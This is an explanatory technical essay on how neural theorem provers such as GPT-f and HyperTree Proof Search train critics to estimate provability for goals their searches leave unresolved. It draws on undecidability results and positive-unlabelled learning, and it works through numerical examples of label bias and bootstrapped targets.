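# Learned provability estimates as stand-ins for missing verdicts in automated theorem proving

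## Why a proof search may never return a verdict

Automated theorem proving, a branch of computer science that dates from the 1950s, builds programs to find mathematical proofs. Many of the newer programs work inside a proof assistant, such as Lean or Metamath, which is software in which people write proofs in a formal language and a machine checks every step. Writing such proofs by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took more than 20 person-years, as Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) note in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*. Neural theorem provers use trained networks to do part of this work.

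Some of these provers contain a network that takes a statement the search has not yet proved and estimates either the chance that the search will prove it or the amount of work that remains. The network writes no proofs itself. Its output, called a provability estimate, matters because the proof assistant can confirm a proof once the search finds one, but a search that finds nothing usually gives no verdict. This is partly because of a theorem of logic, which applies however fast the computer is.

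### Proof by reduction to smaller goals

In a proof assistant, the statement to prove is called a goal. A tactic is a proof step that either proves the goal or replaces it with subgoals, which together imply it. Lample and colleagues open with a small example in Lean, where n, m and k are natural numbers with n ≤ m, and the goal is n + k ≤ m + k.

The tactic `induction k` turns this goal into two subgoals. The base case, n + 0 ≤ m + 0, is just the assumption n ≤ m, so the tactic `exact`, which closes a goal using an available fact, finishes it. The induction step is to prove n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1 given n + k ≤ m + k. Lean's library has a theorem that a + 1 ≤ b + 1 holds exactly when a ≤ b. Rewriting with that theorem leaves n + k ≤ m + k, which is given, so `exact` closes this subgoal too. No subgoals remain, so the proof is complete.

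Working from the statement back to known facts in this way is called backward proving. The kernel, the small trusted part of the proof assistant, accepts or rejects the finished proof. Tactics are programs and sometimes produce incorrect proofs, so Lample and colleagues ran Lean's kernel after every tactic.

A search can go wrong more easily than the example suggests. Because inequality is transitive, the first step could instead have split the goal into n + k ≤ n and n ≤ m + k. Lean would accept this step because the two subgoals together imply the goal. But n + k ≤ n is false when k is 1, so it cannot be proved for every k. Lample and colleagues write that a weak move in chess or Go does not necessarily lose the game, whereas tactics in theorem proving frequently lead to subgoals that can no longer be proved, and the search then wastes much of its budget (the limit on time, search steps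 or computation for a goal) on them. Each goal also has an unlimited number of possible tactics, and the number of goals grows exponentially with depth. A program therefore needs some way to tell which subgoals can be proved, but logic limits how well any program can do this.

### A list with no end

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the usual requirements on a formal system. An algorithm must be able to tell whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules of inference. An algorithm can therefore also tell whether a finite sequence of formulas is a proof.

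A program can go through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, check whether each one is a proof, and print the conclusion of each proof it finds. Every provable statement is eventually printed. Logicians call a set semi-decidable if a program can list its members in this way. If a statement is provable, the program will confirm it after finitely many steps. If it isn't, the search may never establish that, because a statement missing from the first billion lines could still appear later.

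Turing (1936) proved that no program, however clever, can recognise unprovable statements in general, and Alonzo Church reached the same result independently that year. Turing first showed that no method can decide, for every computing machine, whether it ever prints the symbol 0. He then reduced this problem to provability by constructing, for each machine M, a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when M ever prints 0. A method for deciding provability would therefore also decide whether any given machine ever prints 0, so no such method can exist.

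Proof assistants do not work in first-order logic alone, but the undecidability result holds for every consistent formal system that contains or can interpret Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory with seven axioms about successor, addition and multiplication, and no induction. Any system meant for general mathematics is much stronger. The main Metamath library rests on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and Lean defines the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. Some weaker systems are decidable, including the theory of addition alone on the natural numbers and the first-order theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. A prover confined to one of those could in principle always return a verdict.

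### Four cases

A search that samples its steps can use up its budget without finding a proof, even if the goal has one that fits within the budget, because it can miss the right steps. A search that tried everything up to the limit would have found the proof.

The goal may also be provable, but only beyond the budget. No fixed budget removes this case. A finite alphabet yields only finitely many strings up to any given length, and a system with arithmetic proves infinitely many theorems, so for every N there are infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof is longer than N. *Long and short proofs* credits this fact to Norwood. Giving longer statements a larger budget by some computable rule does not help either. If a computable function of the statement bounded the length of its shortest proof, one could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every string up to that bound,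 but no algorithm can decide this.

Some theorems with short statements have only long proofs. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) describes one family of them, due to Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák. For a standard theory of arithmetic T, the family consists of the sentences "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols", one for each n. T proves every sentence in the family, but each proof has more than about n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero. Because a short formula can define an enormous n, a short sentence of this kind can require an enormous proof.

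Or the goal may be refutable, meaning that its negation has a proof. The subgoal n + k ≤ n from the bad opening above, read as a claim about all n and k, is refutable because it fails when k = 1.

In the remaining case, the system proves neither the statement nor its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that every consistent system of the kind described has such statements. The best-known natural example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, which ZFC neither proves nor refutes. Whether a statement can be proved or refuted always depends on the system. Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of natural numbers always reach zero, has a proof, but Peano arithmetic (Robinson arithmetic with induction added) is too weak to prove it.

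A prover can look for a proof and a disproof side by side. With unlimited time, this settles the first three cases, because the search eventually finds any proof or disproof that exists. In the fourth case there is neither, so the search never halts. Turing made the same observation from the other direction. If every formula or its negation were provable, one could decide any formula by waiting to see which of the two was proved first. In practice, a prover stops long before this matters. If it has found neither a proof nor a disproof, the goal is unresolved, and it may be impossible to tell from the search record which case the goal belongs to.

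### Why the errors never run out

A network that predicts provability always gives an answer quickly, but it must sometimes be wrong because no decision procedure for provability exists. It must make infinitely many mistakes, since a finite number could be corrected with a lookup table, and the network and table together would then be a decision procedure. More training therefore cannot remove all the mistakes.

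Let f be any computable predictor that outputs yes or no for every statement, such as a network whose score is rounded at one half. Suppose f is wrong on only finitely many statements. Then a finite table lists exactly those statements with their correct answers. A new program can look up its input in the table and run f if the input is not there. This program always halts and is always right, so it decides provability, which Church and Turing proved impossible. So f is wrong on infinitely many statements. The argument holds even if nobody could find the table, because the theorem rules out every such program, known or unknown. Computability theorists routinely use this step. For example, one proof in *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability* (2016) shows that a set is computable by recovering another set that differs from it in only finitely many places.

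This argument does not limit accuracy on a finite benchmark, since a lookup table could hold every answer. It also does not determine whether the errors are wrong "provable" or wrong "unprovable" verdicts. A prover that returns "unprovable" whenever its budget runs out is never wrong when it returns "provable". It makes infinitely many errors, all on theorems it failed to prove in time.

A predictor can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. We can measure how rare the errors are by numbering all the statements and tracking the share of the first n that the predictor gets wrong as n grows. Astor, Hirschfeldt and Jockusch (2018), in *Dense computability, upper cones, and minimal pairs*, distinguish errors of omission, where an algorithm gives no answer, from errors of commission, where it gives a wrong one. An algorithm that makes only errors of omission, such as a kernel-checked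 search, is always correct when it answers, and one can require that it nearly always answer. An algorithm that makes only errors of commission, such as a rounded critic, always answers, and one can require that it nearly always be correct. For some sets only the first requirement can be met, and for others only the second.

However, an algorithm can be right almost everywhere and still be useless. If a set contains a negligible share of all numbers, always answering "no" is almost always correct but never identifies a member. How often an algorithm is right also depends on how the problem is written down. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, give an example from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. For Turing machines whose tape has an end on one side, an algorithm can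 answer correctly for a share of machines that approaches 100% as the machines grow, because most machines quickly run off the end of the tape. That argument fails for tapes without an end, and whether such an algorithm exists for them was still an open question in 2015.

Astor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Albert Meyer, who said the practical hope of mechanical theorem proving was that a reasonable fraction of "interesting" sentences might be decidable, even though the whole set is not. He then dropped the restriction to interesting sentences to get a precise mathematical question. Builders of provers cannot drop it, because an error rate for a provability estimate is meaningful only for a stated collection of goals, which should be the goals a search actually encounters.

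### Provable within a budget

The problem becomes decidable if the length of the proof is bounded. Gödel (1956) noted in a letter to John von Neumann that a machine can determine, for any formula F and number n, whether F has a proof of n symbols. He asked how many steps the best machine would need in the worst case, and called this number φ(n). If φ(n) grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Mathematicians could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

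Trying every string is impractical, since 50 symbols give about 10^170 strings of length 100. Buss (1995) showed in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that deciding whether a formula has a proof within a given length is NP-complete, even for propositional logic, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". NP is the class of problems whose positive answers are quick to check, given the right evidence. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in that class, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all the others. Nobody has found one, and most researchers doubt that any exists. Gödel thought the growth he described was entirely possible. In his 2021 talk, Buss gave a plausible argument against it, though not a proof, from the premise that mathematical discovery is inherently hard for people and machines alike.

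Working provers try only the tactics proposed by a policy, a network that suggests tactics for a goal, rather than searching exhaustively. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) typically let their Metamath prover GPT-f expand 128 goals per attempt and sample 32 tactics for each, for a maximum of 4,096 tactics. With a larger allowance of 256 expansions and 32 attempts per theorem, their best model proved 56.22% of a held-out test set. Every theorem in that set came from the Metamath library and already had a proof, so the search failed on about 44% of the theorems even though they were provable.

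What a critic can learn from such a search is therefore narrower than provability. A critic is the network that scores a goal, and many papers call it a value network. Lample and colleagues describe theirs as an estimate of "our ability to find a proof", which is the right way to put it. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, write the corresponding probability out in full, for the purpose of training policies. Let c be the complete state of a search: its open goals, meaning those it has still to prove, together with everything in its memory, including the remaining budget. Let J(c) be the probability that the search ever finds a proof from there. Then J(c) = 1 if c already contains a finished proof, and J(c) = 0 if the budget is gone and there is none. Otherwise

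J(c) = Σₓ S(x | c) · Σᵧ π(y | x) · J(c′)

where S(x | c) is the probability that the search algorithm picks the open goal x, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy proposes tactic y for it, and c′ is the state of the search after trying that tactic. Three things enter this value besides the mathematics: the search algorithm, the policy and the remaining budget.

Even when a goal is provable in one step, the chance of finding the proof can depend heavily on the policy and the number of attempts. Suppose a single tactic closes the goal and the proof assistant rejects everything else the policy proposes. If the policy proposes the right tactic with probability 0.1 on each attempt, the chance of a proof within N attempts is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 65% for 10 attempts and 99.5% for 50. If the probability is 0.001 instead, the chance within 50 attempts is about 5%.

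So even a perfectly accurate low score is no evidence that a goal is false unless one knows a good deal about the prover. A score also goes out of date when the policy improves. The advantage of the narrower event is that anyone can observe it by running the search. The critic is useful because it takes almost no compute, while the search uses the whole budget.

### The guess and the missing verdict

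Provers also need verdicts to improve. In expert iteration, a program searches for proofs, retrains its networks on what it found, and searches again with the better networks. Polu and Sutskever saw this as a strategy of continuous self-improvement. Other systems use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to raise a numerical score, the reward. The natural reward is 1 for a proof that the kernel accepts. Unresolved goals are a problem for both methods. They are often the majority on hard problems, and they include the goals just out of reach, from which a prover would have most to learn. Counting them all as failures marks provable statements as bad, while leaving them out restricts training to what the prover can already do.

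A provability estimate supplies a number for goals where the search returns no verdict. How much a wrong estimate matters depends heavily on how the system uses it. If the estimate only decides which open goal the search tries next, a mistake wastes time and the search may miss a proof, but the kernel still checks any proof it finds. If the estimate becomes a training label or a reward, the kernel does not check it, and the next network is trained on the mistake.

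## Training a critic on goals that were never settled

A critic learns from records of earlier searches, which contain both goals that the search proved and goals that it left open. Training needs a target value for every goal it uses. The target for a proved goal is 1, but nobody knows the right target for an open goal. GPT-f, a Metamath prover from 2020, used 0 for all open goals. HyperTree Proof Search, two years later, used 0 for some open goals and an average of its critic's earlier estimates for many of the others. The two methods introduce different kinds of error into the training data.

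### Labels from the search record

Polu and Sutskever trained GPT-f's critic with what they called an outcome objective. An attempt to prove a theorem generates many intermediate goals. They labelled a goal P if the search proved it, even if the final proof didn't use it, and N if the search never resolved it. Each training example is a line of text with the goal, the keyword OUTCOME and the letter, and the network learns to predict the letter.

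GPT-f is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every token (a short unit of text) that might come next. Its provability estimate for a goal is the probability it assigns to P after the goal and the keyword. The same network serves as the critic and proposes the tactics. An estimate takes one pass through the network, whereas a proposed tactic takes one pass per token.

If a goal's label is t (1 for P, 0 for N) and the network predicts P with probability p, the training penalty is −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p). The total penalty over a group of goals that the network cannot tell apart is smallest when p equals the fraction of them labelled P, so a perfectly fitted critic outputs that fraction. Whether the fraction is a good estimate of anything else depends on how the labels were produced.

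Polu and Sutskever first trained the network only to propose tactics. They then searched for proofs of the training theorems, using the policy's confidence to choose which goal to expand next, and labelled the goals each search visited. They retrained the network to propose tactics and predict these labels, searched again using the critic to choose goals, and repeated the cycle. One pass over the training set took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so they stopped after two rounds.

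The training data also includes every goal from the human-written proofs in the training set, labelled P, even if GPT-f could not have proved it. Each goal appears only once, labelled P if any of its copies was labelled P. This is reasonable, since a proof found once remains a proof, but it means that a P records only that some search or some person has proved the goal at least once. A goal that comes up often is therefore more likely to be labelled P than a rare goal of the same difficulty. For example, if a search has a 30% chance of proving a goal and four searches come across it, the label will be P with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

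To measure what the critic added, Polu and Sutskever compared their full method with a version that trained the policy on the newly found proofs but had no critic. After two rounds, the model with 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) proved 38.34% of about 1,000 validation theorems without the critic and 40.70% with it. The model with 700 million parameters proved 43.15% without the critic and 47.21% with it. This larger model had started at 42.56%, so nearly all of its improvement came with the critic.

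The differences amount to roughly 24 theorems for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. The standard error of a single percentage on 1,000 theorems is about 1.5 points, but the comparison is more precise than that because both versions were tested on the same theorems. The result is also supported by the critic's lead in both rounds at both sizes, which roughly doubled from the first round to the second. The experiment can't separate the critic's direct effect on the search from its indirect effect on the policy, because changing the search order also changes which proofs the policy trains on.

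### What an N label can mean

A P label is certain because the Metamath verifier has checked the proof. An N label covers every way a search can fail, including some that have little to do with the goal. All the goals in a search share GPT-f's budget of 128 expansions. If the search expands a goal last, it samples 32 tactics for that goal and never expands the subgoals, so the goal is labeled N unless one of those tactics proves it outright. A goal near the start of the same search is also labeled N if it stays open, though the search could have made a hundred expansions beneath it.

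The library's theorems all have proofs, so every N would be wrong, and the number of wrong labels depends on the budget. With 256 expansions per attempt, the larger model proved 42.90% of the validation theorems in two attempts, 47.29% in four, 51.26% in eight, 54.05% in 16 and 56.50% in 32. Going from two attempts to 32 would thus have changed about 136 labels in 1,000 from N to P, with the same theorems and network, and the last doubling still added 2.45 percentage points.

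Labelling the human-proved goals as P corrects this error for the training theorems and for any goal that appears in their human proofs. It does not correct the error for goals that GPT-f's tactics produced and no person wrote down, and a critic most needs to judge these goals during a search.

Failed searches from a newer prover suggest that proof searches usually fail because they run out of budget. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) examined failures on theorems about the correctness of systems software. Only 3.7% of the failed searches on its test sets stalled before depth 10. Most went much deeper and then exhausted their budget. On 241 unproved validation theorems, the prover tried 7.77 million tactics, about 32,000 per theorem, and 69.8% of the tactics raised an error.

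However, depth is weak evidence that a goal is provable, because a search can go many steps into a branch that contains a false subgoal. In the same study, Sledgehammer, a tool that passes goals to conventional automated provers, closed none of the goals left over from the 241 theorems. Some of those goals may be provable but hard and others unprovable, and an N label would not distinguish them.

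### Learning from positive and unlabelled goals

Statisticians call data like this positive and unlabelled, because some of the positive examples are labelled and none of the negative ones are. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases. A patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may not have it, or may never have gone to a doctor. The simplest and most naive assumption, according to Bekker and Davis, is that all unlabelled examples are negative. GPT-f's outcome objective relies on this assumption for every goal without a known proof.

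The effect on a fitted critic follows from one line of probability. For a goal that looks like x,

Pr(proved | x) = Pr(provable | x) · Pr(proved | provable, x)

because a search never proves an unprovable goal. The labels teach the critic the left-hand side. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, considered the case in which the last factor is the same constant c for every positive example, so that the labelled positives are a random sample of all the positives. The critic's score is then the true probability multiplied by c.

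For example, a critic might be unable to tell 100 goals apart, of which 60 are provable and the search proves 40. The other 60 goals, including 20 provable ones, get the label N. A critic that fits these labels perfectly scores every goal 0.4, although each has a 0.6 chance of being provable. Here c, the fraction of provable goals that the search proves, is 40/60, or two thirds, and dividing 0.4 by two thirds gives 0.6. With this c, no score should exceed two thirds, even for a goal that is certain to be provable.

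Elkan and Noto also derived a correction that works on the labels rather than on the scores. If g is the score of an unlabelled example, the probability that it is a hidden positive is

w = ((1 − c) / c) · (g / (1 − g))

For the goals above, w is ½ · ⅔, or one third. Each of the 60 unresolved goals then counts as one third of a positive and two thirds of a negative. Together they contribute 20 positives, the number the search missed.

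Both corrections require c. Elkan and Noto estimated it as the classifier's average score on labelled positives held out of training. In a test on 500 positive and 1,000 negative artificial data points, with a random 20% of the positives labelled, they got 0.1928 from only 20 held-out labelled examples, against a true value of 0.2. For a prover, one can measure c more directly by running the prover on theorems with known proofs and counting how many it proves. GPT-f, for example, proved 47.21% of its validation theorems. But that rate applies to theorems that people chose to put in a library, and the goals that arise inside a search can be much easier or much harder.

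The more serious difficulty is that a search proves the easy goals rather than a random sample of the provable ones. Bekker and Davis define the propensity score as the chance that a positive example gets its label, given what the example looks like. For a prover, this is the chance that the current policy, within the current budget, proves a goal that has a proof. Short proofs are generally easier to find than long ones, so the propensity score varies widely from goal to goal.

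Suppose the critic can now sort the 100 goals into two kinds. Fifty are short arithmetic statements, of which 25 are provable, and the search proves 24. The other fifty are longer statements like those in textbooks, of which 35 are provable, and the search proves 16. As before, 60 goals are provable in total and the search proves 40.

| Kind of goal | Provable | Proved by the search | Fitted score | Score divided by ⅔ | True share provable |
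|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short arithmetic goals | 25 | 24 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 50 longer textbook goals | 35 | 16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The critic ranks the arithmetic goals higher, although the textbook goals are more often provable. Dividing by c brings the overall average back to 0.6, but both individual scores are still wrong and the order is still reversed.

Under a milder kind of bias, the score still ranks examples correctly. Bekker and Davis prove this for the case where examples that are more likely to be positive are also more likely to be labeled when they are positive, which makes the score a product of two quantities that rise together. Proof search does not reliably meet this condition. A statement copied from a textbook is almost certainly provable but may be too hard for the prover. A random equation between small numbers is often false, but if it is true, the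 proof is easy.

This problem also occurs outside theorem proving. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) reports that real data often violate the assumption of random labelling, and that classifiers improved when their training took estimated propensity scores into account. Such scores are hard to obtain. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, current methods must either estimate them or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labels arise. The builder of a prover is better placed than a doctor with old records, because the builder can rerun a sample of the unresolved goals with a far larger budget. The share that the longer search proves is a lower limit on the share of hidden positives, and the builder can calculate it separately for each kind of goal.

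Whether any of this is an error depends on what the score is for. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that a classifier that treats the label as the true class estimates the chance of being labelled, whereas the usual aim is to estimate the chance of being positive. The chance of being labelled is useful for deciding how to allocate a search's remaining budget. The search will probably fail on the textbook goals, and 0.32 accurately describes its chance of success. *VERITAS* (2026), a more recent prover, explicitly defines its critic's estimate as the probability that the search will succeed.

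Low scores can harm even a search when the prover multiplies them. GPT-f scores a tactic's subgoals by the product of their estimates, since it needs to prove all of them. Suppose one tactic leaves a single subgoal with a true chance of 0.5, and another leaves two subgoals with true chances of 0.8 each, for a product of 0.64. If labels are missing at random and c is two thirds, the critic gives the single subgoal 0.33 and the pair 0.53 · 0.53, or 0.28, so the worse tactic gets the higher score. Missing labels bias the search against any step that splits a goal into several parts.

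### Targets between 0 and 1

HyperTree Proof Search keeps more of the information in a search record. Lample and colleagues sort the goals of a search into three classes. A goal is solved if some tactic finishes it or leaves only solved subgoals. It is invalid if every tactic the policy proposed for it was rejected by the proof assistant or led to an invalid subgoal. Any other goal is unsolved. The critic's training target is 1 for a solved goal and 0 for an invalid one. Unsolved goals that the search visited often enough get a target between 0 and 1, and the critic does not train on the rest.

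Calling a goal "invalid" overstates the evidence, which is only that a particular sample of tactics failed. The policy might have proposed a working tactic on the next try. The number of tactics per goal varied between searches, from 8 to 48. If each proposal independently has a 5% chance of working, the probability that all of them fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%, with 8 proposals and 9% with 48. The same provable goal could thus get a target of 0 in one search and 1 in another. The mistake can also spread, since a goal whose other tactics have all failed becomes invalid as soon as its last remaining subgoal does. The search then removes the tactics that lead to invalid goals, so it cannot correct the mistake.

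An invalid goal has had a full set of tactics tried on it, all of which failed, but for most unsolved goals the search has not finished. Their targets come from statistics that the search already keeps. On each pass, the search starts from the theorem and chooses a tactic for every goal it reaches, until it comes to goals that it has not yet expanded. It expands these and gives each one a value, which is 1 if the goal is now solved, 0 if it is invalid, and the critic's estimate otherwise. It then works back up to the theorem, giving each goal the product of its subgoals' values. For every tactic it used, the search counts the visits, N, and adds up the values, W, so W/N is the tactic's average value. The critic's target for an unsolved goal is this ratio for the tactic that the search currently ranks highest there.

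Lample and colleagues illustrate a pass with a small example. A tactic leaves two subgoals, which lead down to three unexpanded goals. Expansion solves one of the three, and the critic rates the others at 0.1 and 0.4. The value passed back to the top is 1 · 0.1 · 0.4, or 0.04. The tactic had one earlier visit, with a value of 0.5, so W is now 0.54, N is 2, and the average is 0.27. If this goal later served as a training example with these statistics, 0.27 would be its target. Of the three values multiplied in the new pass, the search established only the 1 for the solved goal, and the critic estimated the other two.

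### Soft targets, hard targets and no critic

Lample and colleagues compared these soft targets with hard targets, set by GPT-f's rule of 1 for solved goals and 0 for all others, and with a search that had no critic. They ran the comparison on the Metamath library and on Equations, an environment they built in which the prover derives equalities and inequalities from simple rules. The Equations test set consists of 160 identities, such as cosh(3x) = 4 cosh(x)³ − 3 cosh(x), for which they supplied no proofs. The prover trained while it searched, and on Equations it searched only for proofs of these identities.

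| Test set | Soft targets | No critic | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, identities proved at least once during training | 78.1% | 65.6% | 63.1% |
| Metamath validation, 8 attempts per theorem | 68.6% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| Metamath test, 8 attempts per theorem | 57.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% |

On Equations, a critic trained on hard targets did worse than no critic. Lample and colleagues conclude that setting all unsolved goals to zero is "too pessimistic". Their search without a critic also had some guidance. It gave every unexpanded goal a value of 0.5, and because values multiply, a partial proof with k open goals was worth 0.5 to the power k. This crude but sensible rule favours partial proofs with fewer goals left to prove, and a critic is only worth having if it improves on that rule.

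A critic trained with hard targets may not manage this on difficult problems. Early in training the prover fails on most of the identities, so most of the goals it attempts get a target of 0, and the critic learns to score similar goals low. In this search an untried tactic starts with a value of 0.5. If the critic rates the subgoals a tactic produces close to 0, that tactic's value falls below that of every untried one, which pushes the search to start new branches instead of continuing old ones. Some of the identities needed proofs of 82 and 117 steps, which such a search is unlikely to find. With a constant estimate of 0.5, a tactic that leaves a single subgoal keeps a value of 0.5, so the search is not pushed away from it in this way. This explanation follows from the rules of the search, but no experiment has isolated the effect.

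The finding that hard targets did worse than no critic is less secure than the percentages suggest. Of 160 identities, 101 (63.1%) were proved with hard targets and 105 (65.6%) with no critic, a difference of four, and Lample and colleagues ran each evaluation only once. In the same set of experiments, fixing the search settings instead of drawing them at random for each search reduced the number proved by seven. The lead of soft targets is more convincing, with 20 more identities proved than with no critic and 24 more than with hard targets.

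On Metamath, hard targets clearly beat having no critic. Soft targets were one point better than hard ones on the validation theorems and no better on the test theorems, so the evidence for them comes mostly from Equations. A plausible reason for the difference is that fewer searches succeed on Equations, so more provable goals wrongly get a target of 0. Before any training on its own searches, the Metamath prover proved 61.0% of the validation theorems in eight attempts. On Equations, a prover without such training never proved more than 36% of the identities, even after about as many attempts as the main run made.

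This also helps reconcile the Equations result with GPT-f, whose hard labels improved its search. GPT-f's training data contained many human-proved goals labeled P, which offset some of the wrong zeros. The Equations identities had no such human-proved goals. GPT-f also used its estimates to sort a queue of open goals, and if all scores are too low by the same factor, goals that stand alone keep their places in the queue. HyperTree Proof Search averages the scores and compares them with a fixed 0.5, so its search depends on the level of the scores as well as their order.

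### Targets made from the critic's own guesses

Soft targets avoid labelling every unsettled goal zero, but they are partly circular because the critic trains on averages of its own earlier output. This practice is common in reinforcement learning and is called bootstrapping. In HyperTree Proof Search, the critic's first guesses had little basis, since Lample and colleagues trained the policy on existing proofs beforehand but left the critic untrained. Such guesses will persist unless something other than the critic's own output corrects them.

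How fast the correction works depends on how much of the target is guesswork. Let v be the true value for a group of goals that look alike to the critic, meaning the chance that the search would prove one of them. Suppose that a share a of the average target comes from the critic's guesses, and that the rest comes from settled goals and is correct on average. A critic that fits its targets perfectly then moves to

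new estimate = (1 − a) · v + a · old estimate

Subtracting v from both sides shows that the new error is a times the old error. If v is 0.6 and the critic starts at 0.2, the error is 0.4. If a is 0.5, the error falls to 0.2, 0.1 and then 0.05 over three rounds. After ten rounds, it is still 0.14 if a is 0.9, and 0.36 if a is 0.99. If a is 1, the targets contain only guesses, so the estimate and its error stay the same.

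Many short rounds therefore do better than a few long ones. HyperTree Proof Search sent new versions of its networks to the searching machines every five minutes, while GPT-f had two rounds in total. When Lample and colleagues slowed the updates on Equations to once an hour or once every six hours, the share of identities proved grew more slowly. This fits the calculation, but the updates also improved the policy, which may well have mattered more.

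The assumption that the settled part of the target is correct is doubtful. In the earlier example of 100 similar goals, 60 are provable and the search proves 40. If 10 of the others turn out to be invalid, 50 remain unsolved, and each unsolved goal gets the critic's current estimate as its target, then the average target is 0.4 plus half the current estimate. A critic that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.725, and eventually converges to 0.8, because the search proved 40 of the 50 goals it settled. Leaving the unsolved goals out of training would have given 0.8 immediately.

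So hard targets give 0.4, as if no unsolved goal were provable, while pure bootstrapping gives 0.8, as if unsolved goals were provable at the same rate as settled ones. The actual share of provable goals is 0.6. Pure bootstrapping overestimates it because searches tend to solve easy goals first.

Actual soft targets fall somewhere between the two, because even an unsolved goal has some evidence attached to it. That evidence can include definite failures but never a complete success, since a pass that solved everything below the goal would solve the goal itself and make its target 1. A pass that leaves the goal unsolved must have ended either in an invalid subgoal, which contributes 0, or in at least one open subgoal, whose value is a guess. Solved subgoals enter the product only as factors of 1. Only the critic's estimates for the goals below can therefore raise an unsolved goal's target,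 and those estimates depend on similar goals that the search has solved elsewhere.

In the example, suppose that a third of the passes through unsolved goals end in invalid subgoals and the rest return the critic's current estimate. The average target becomes 0.4 plus one third of the old estimate, so the critic's estimate settles at 0.6. This equals the share of provable goals only because of the numbers chosen here. The more passes end in invalid subgoals, the lower the estimate settles. Since a subgoal can be labelled "invalid" just because of an unlucky sample of tactics, a weaker policy produces more invalid subgoals and lowers the critic's estimates.

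Multiplying subgoal values can also enlarge the critic's errors. If a tactic leaves two subgoals with true values of 0.9 and the critic rates both at 0.8, the value passed back is 0.64 instead of 0.81, so an error of 0.1 in each estimate becomes an error of 0.17. When a target consists mostly of such products, errors can grow from one round to the next instead of shrinking.

The danger is greatest on problems where the search settles almost no goals. The value of a is then close to 1, so the critic's estimates depend mainly on its initial estimates and on what it has learned from easier goals. Hard targets would not help, because nearly all of them would be 0 whether or not the goals were provable. Only a more successful search or outside proofs, such as the human proofs in GPT-f's training data, can supply the missing positive examples.

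## Predicting the remaining steps instead of the chance of success

A critic that predicts success learns from labels that don't measure progress. In a ten-step proof, the theorem and the goal just before the last step both get the label 1. Many tactics, such as one that rewrites a + b as b + a, change a goal without bringing a proof closer. The new goal is provable exactly when the old one was, so even a perfect predictor of provability would give both the same score. A critic that predicts how many tactics are still needed can show whether a step helped.

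Any finished proof supplies labels for such a critic. In the Lean proof of n + k ≤ m + k from the first section, `induction k` leaves a base case that takes one tactic and an induction step that takes two, so the whole proof takes four. *LeanTree* (2025), a set of tools and data for Lean, records the distance to the end of the proof at every step. An unproved goal has no such count, so builders of these critics have to decide how to handle it.

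In a simple model, the number of remaining steps and the chance of success carry the same information. Suppose a prover finds each step of a proof with the same probability r, independently of the others. Its chance of completing a proof of L steps in one try is then r^L. If r is 0.8, this is 51% for three steps, 11% for ten and about 1% for 20. Multiplying the chances of several subgoals corresponds to adding their lengths. A goal with no proof has infinite length and zero chance of success. Real proofs depart from this model because one hard step can be harder to find than twenty routine ones. The correspondence also fails if the critic never learns about goals that have no proof.

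### Proof sizes in eleven buckets

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) used a version of GPT-f for Lean and replaced its outcome objective with a "proofsize objective". Given a goal, the network predicts one of 11 tokens, each representing a bucket of proof sizes. Bucket 0 is for goals that the search did not prove, which are treated as having infinitely long proofs, and bucket 1 is for proofs of more than 20 tactics. Buckets 2 to 10 cover the shorter proofs, with about two lengths in each and the shortest proofs in bucket 10.

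The search needs a single score for each goal. If the network gives bucket b the probability p_b, the score is

v = (1/10) · Σ b · p_b

The paper's formula divides by 11, the number of buckets, but its example gives a score of 1 to a goal certain to fall in bucket 10, which requires dividing by 10. Both divisors rank the goals in the same order.

Bucket 0 adds nothing to the sum, so the score also equals

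v = (1 − p₀) · (the average of b/10 over the cases where the search proves the goal)

The first factor is the chance of a proof, which the outcome objective trains the model to predict. The second is larger for shorter proofs. A low score can therefore mean that a goal is unlikely to be proved or that its proof is likely to be long.

For example, suppose goal A has a 90% chance of a proof, which would take 30 steps, and goal B has a 20% chance of a proof, which would take two. An outcome critic scores them 0.9 and 0.2, so the search tries A first. The proof-size scores are 0.9 · 0.1, or 0.09, for A and 0.2 · 1, or 0.2, for B, so the search tries B first. Suppose also that proving either goal is enough, and that an attempt on a goal takes as many steps as its proof would have. Starting with B then takes 2 + 0.8 · 30, or 26 steps on average, and starting with A takes 30 + 0.1 · 2, or 30.2.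 So length can matter even when a proof of any length is acceptable. The buckets measure length only crudely, though, since a proof of 25 steps and one of 200 both fall in bucket 1.

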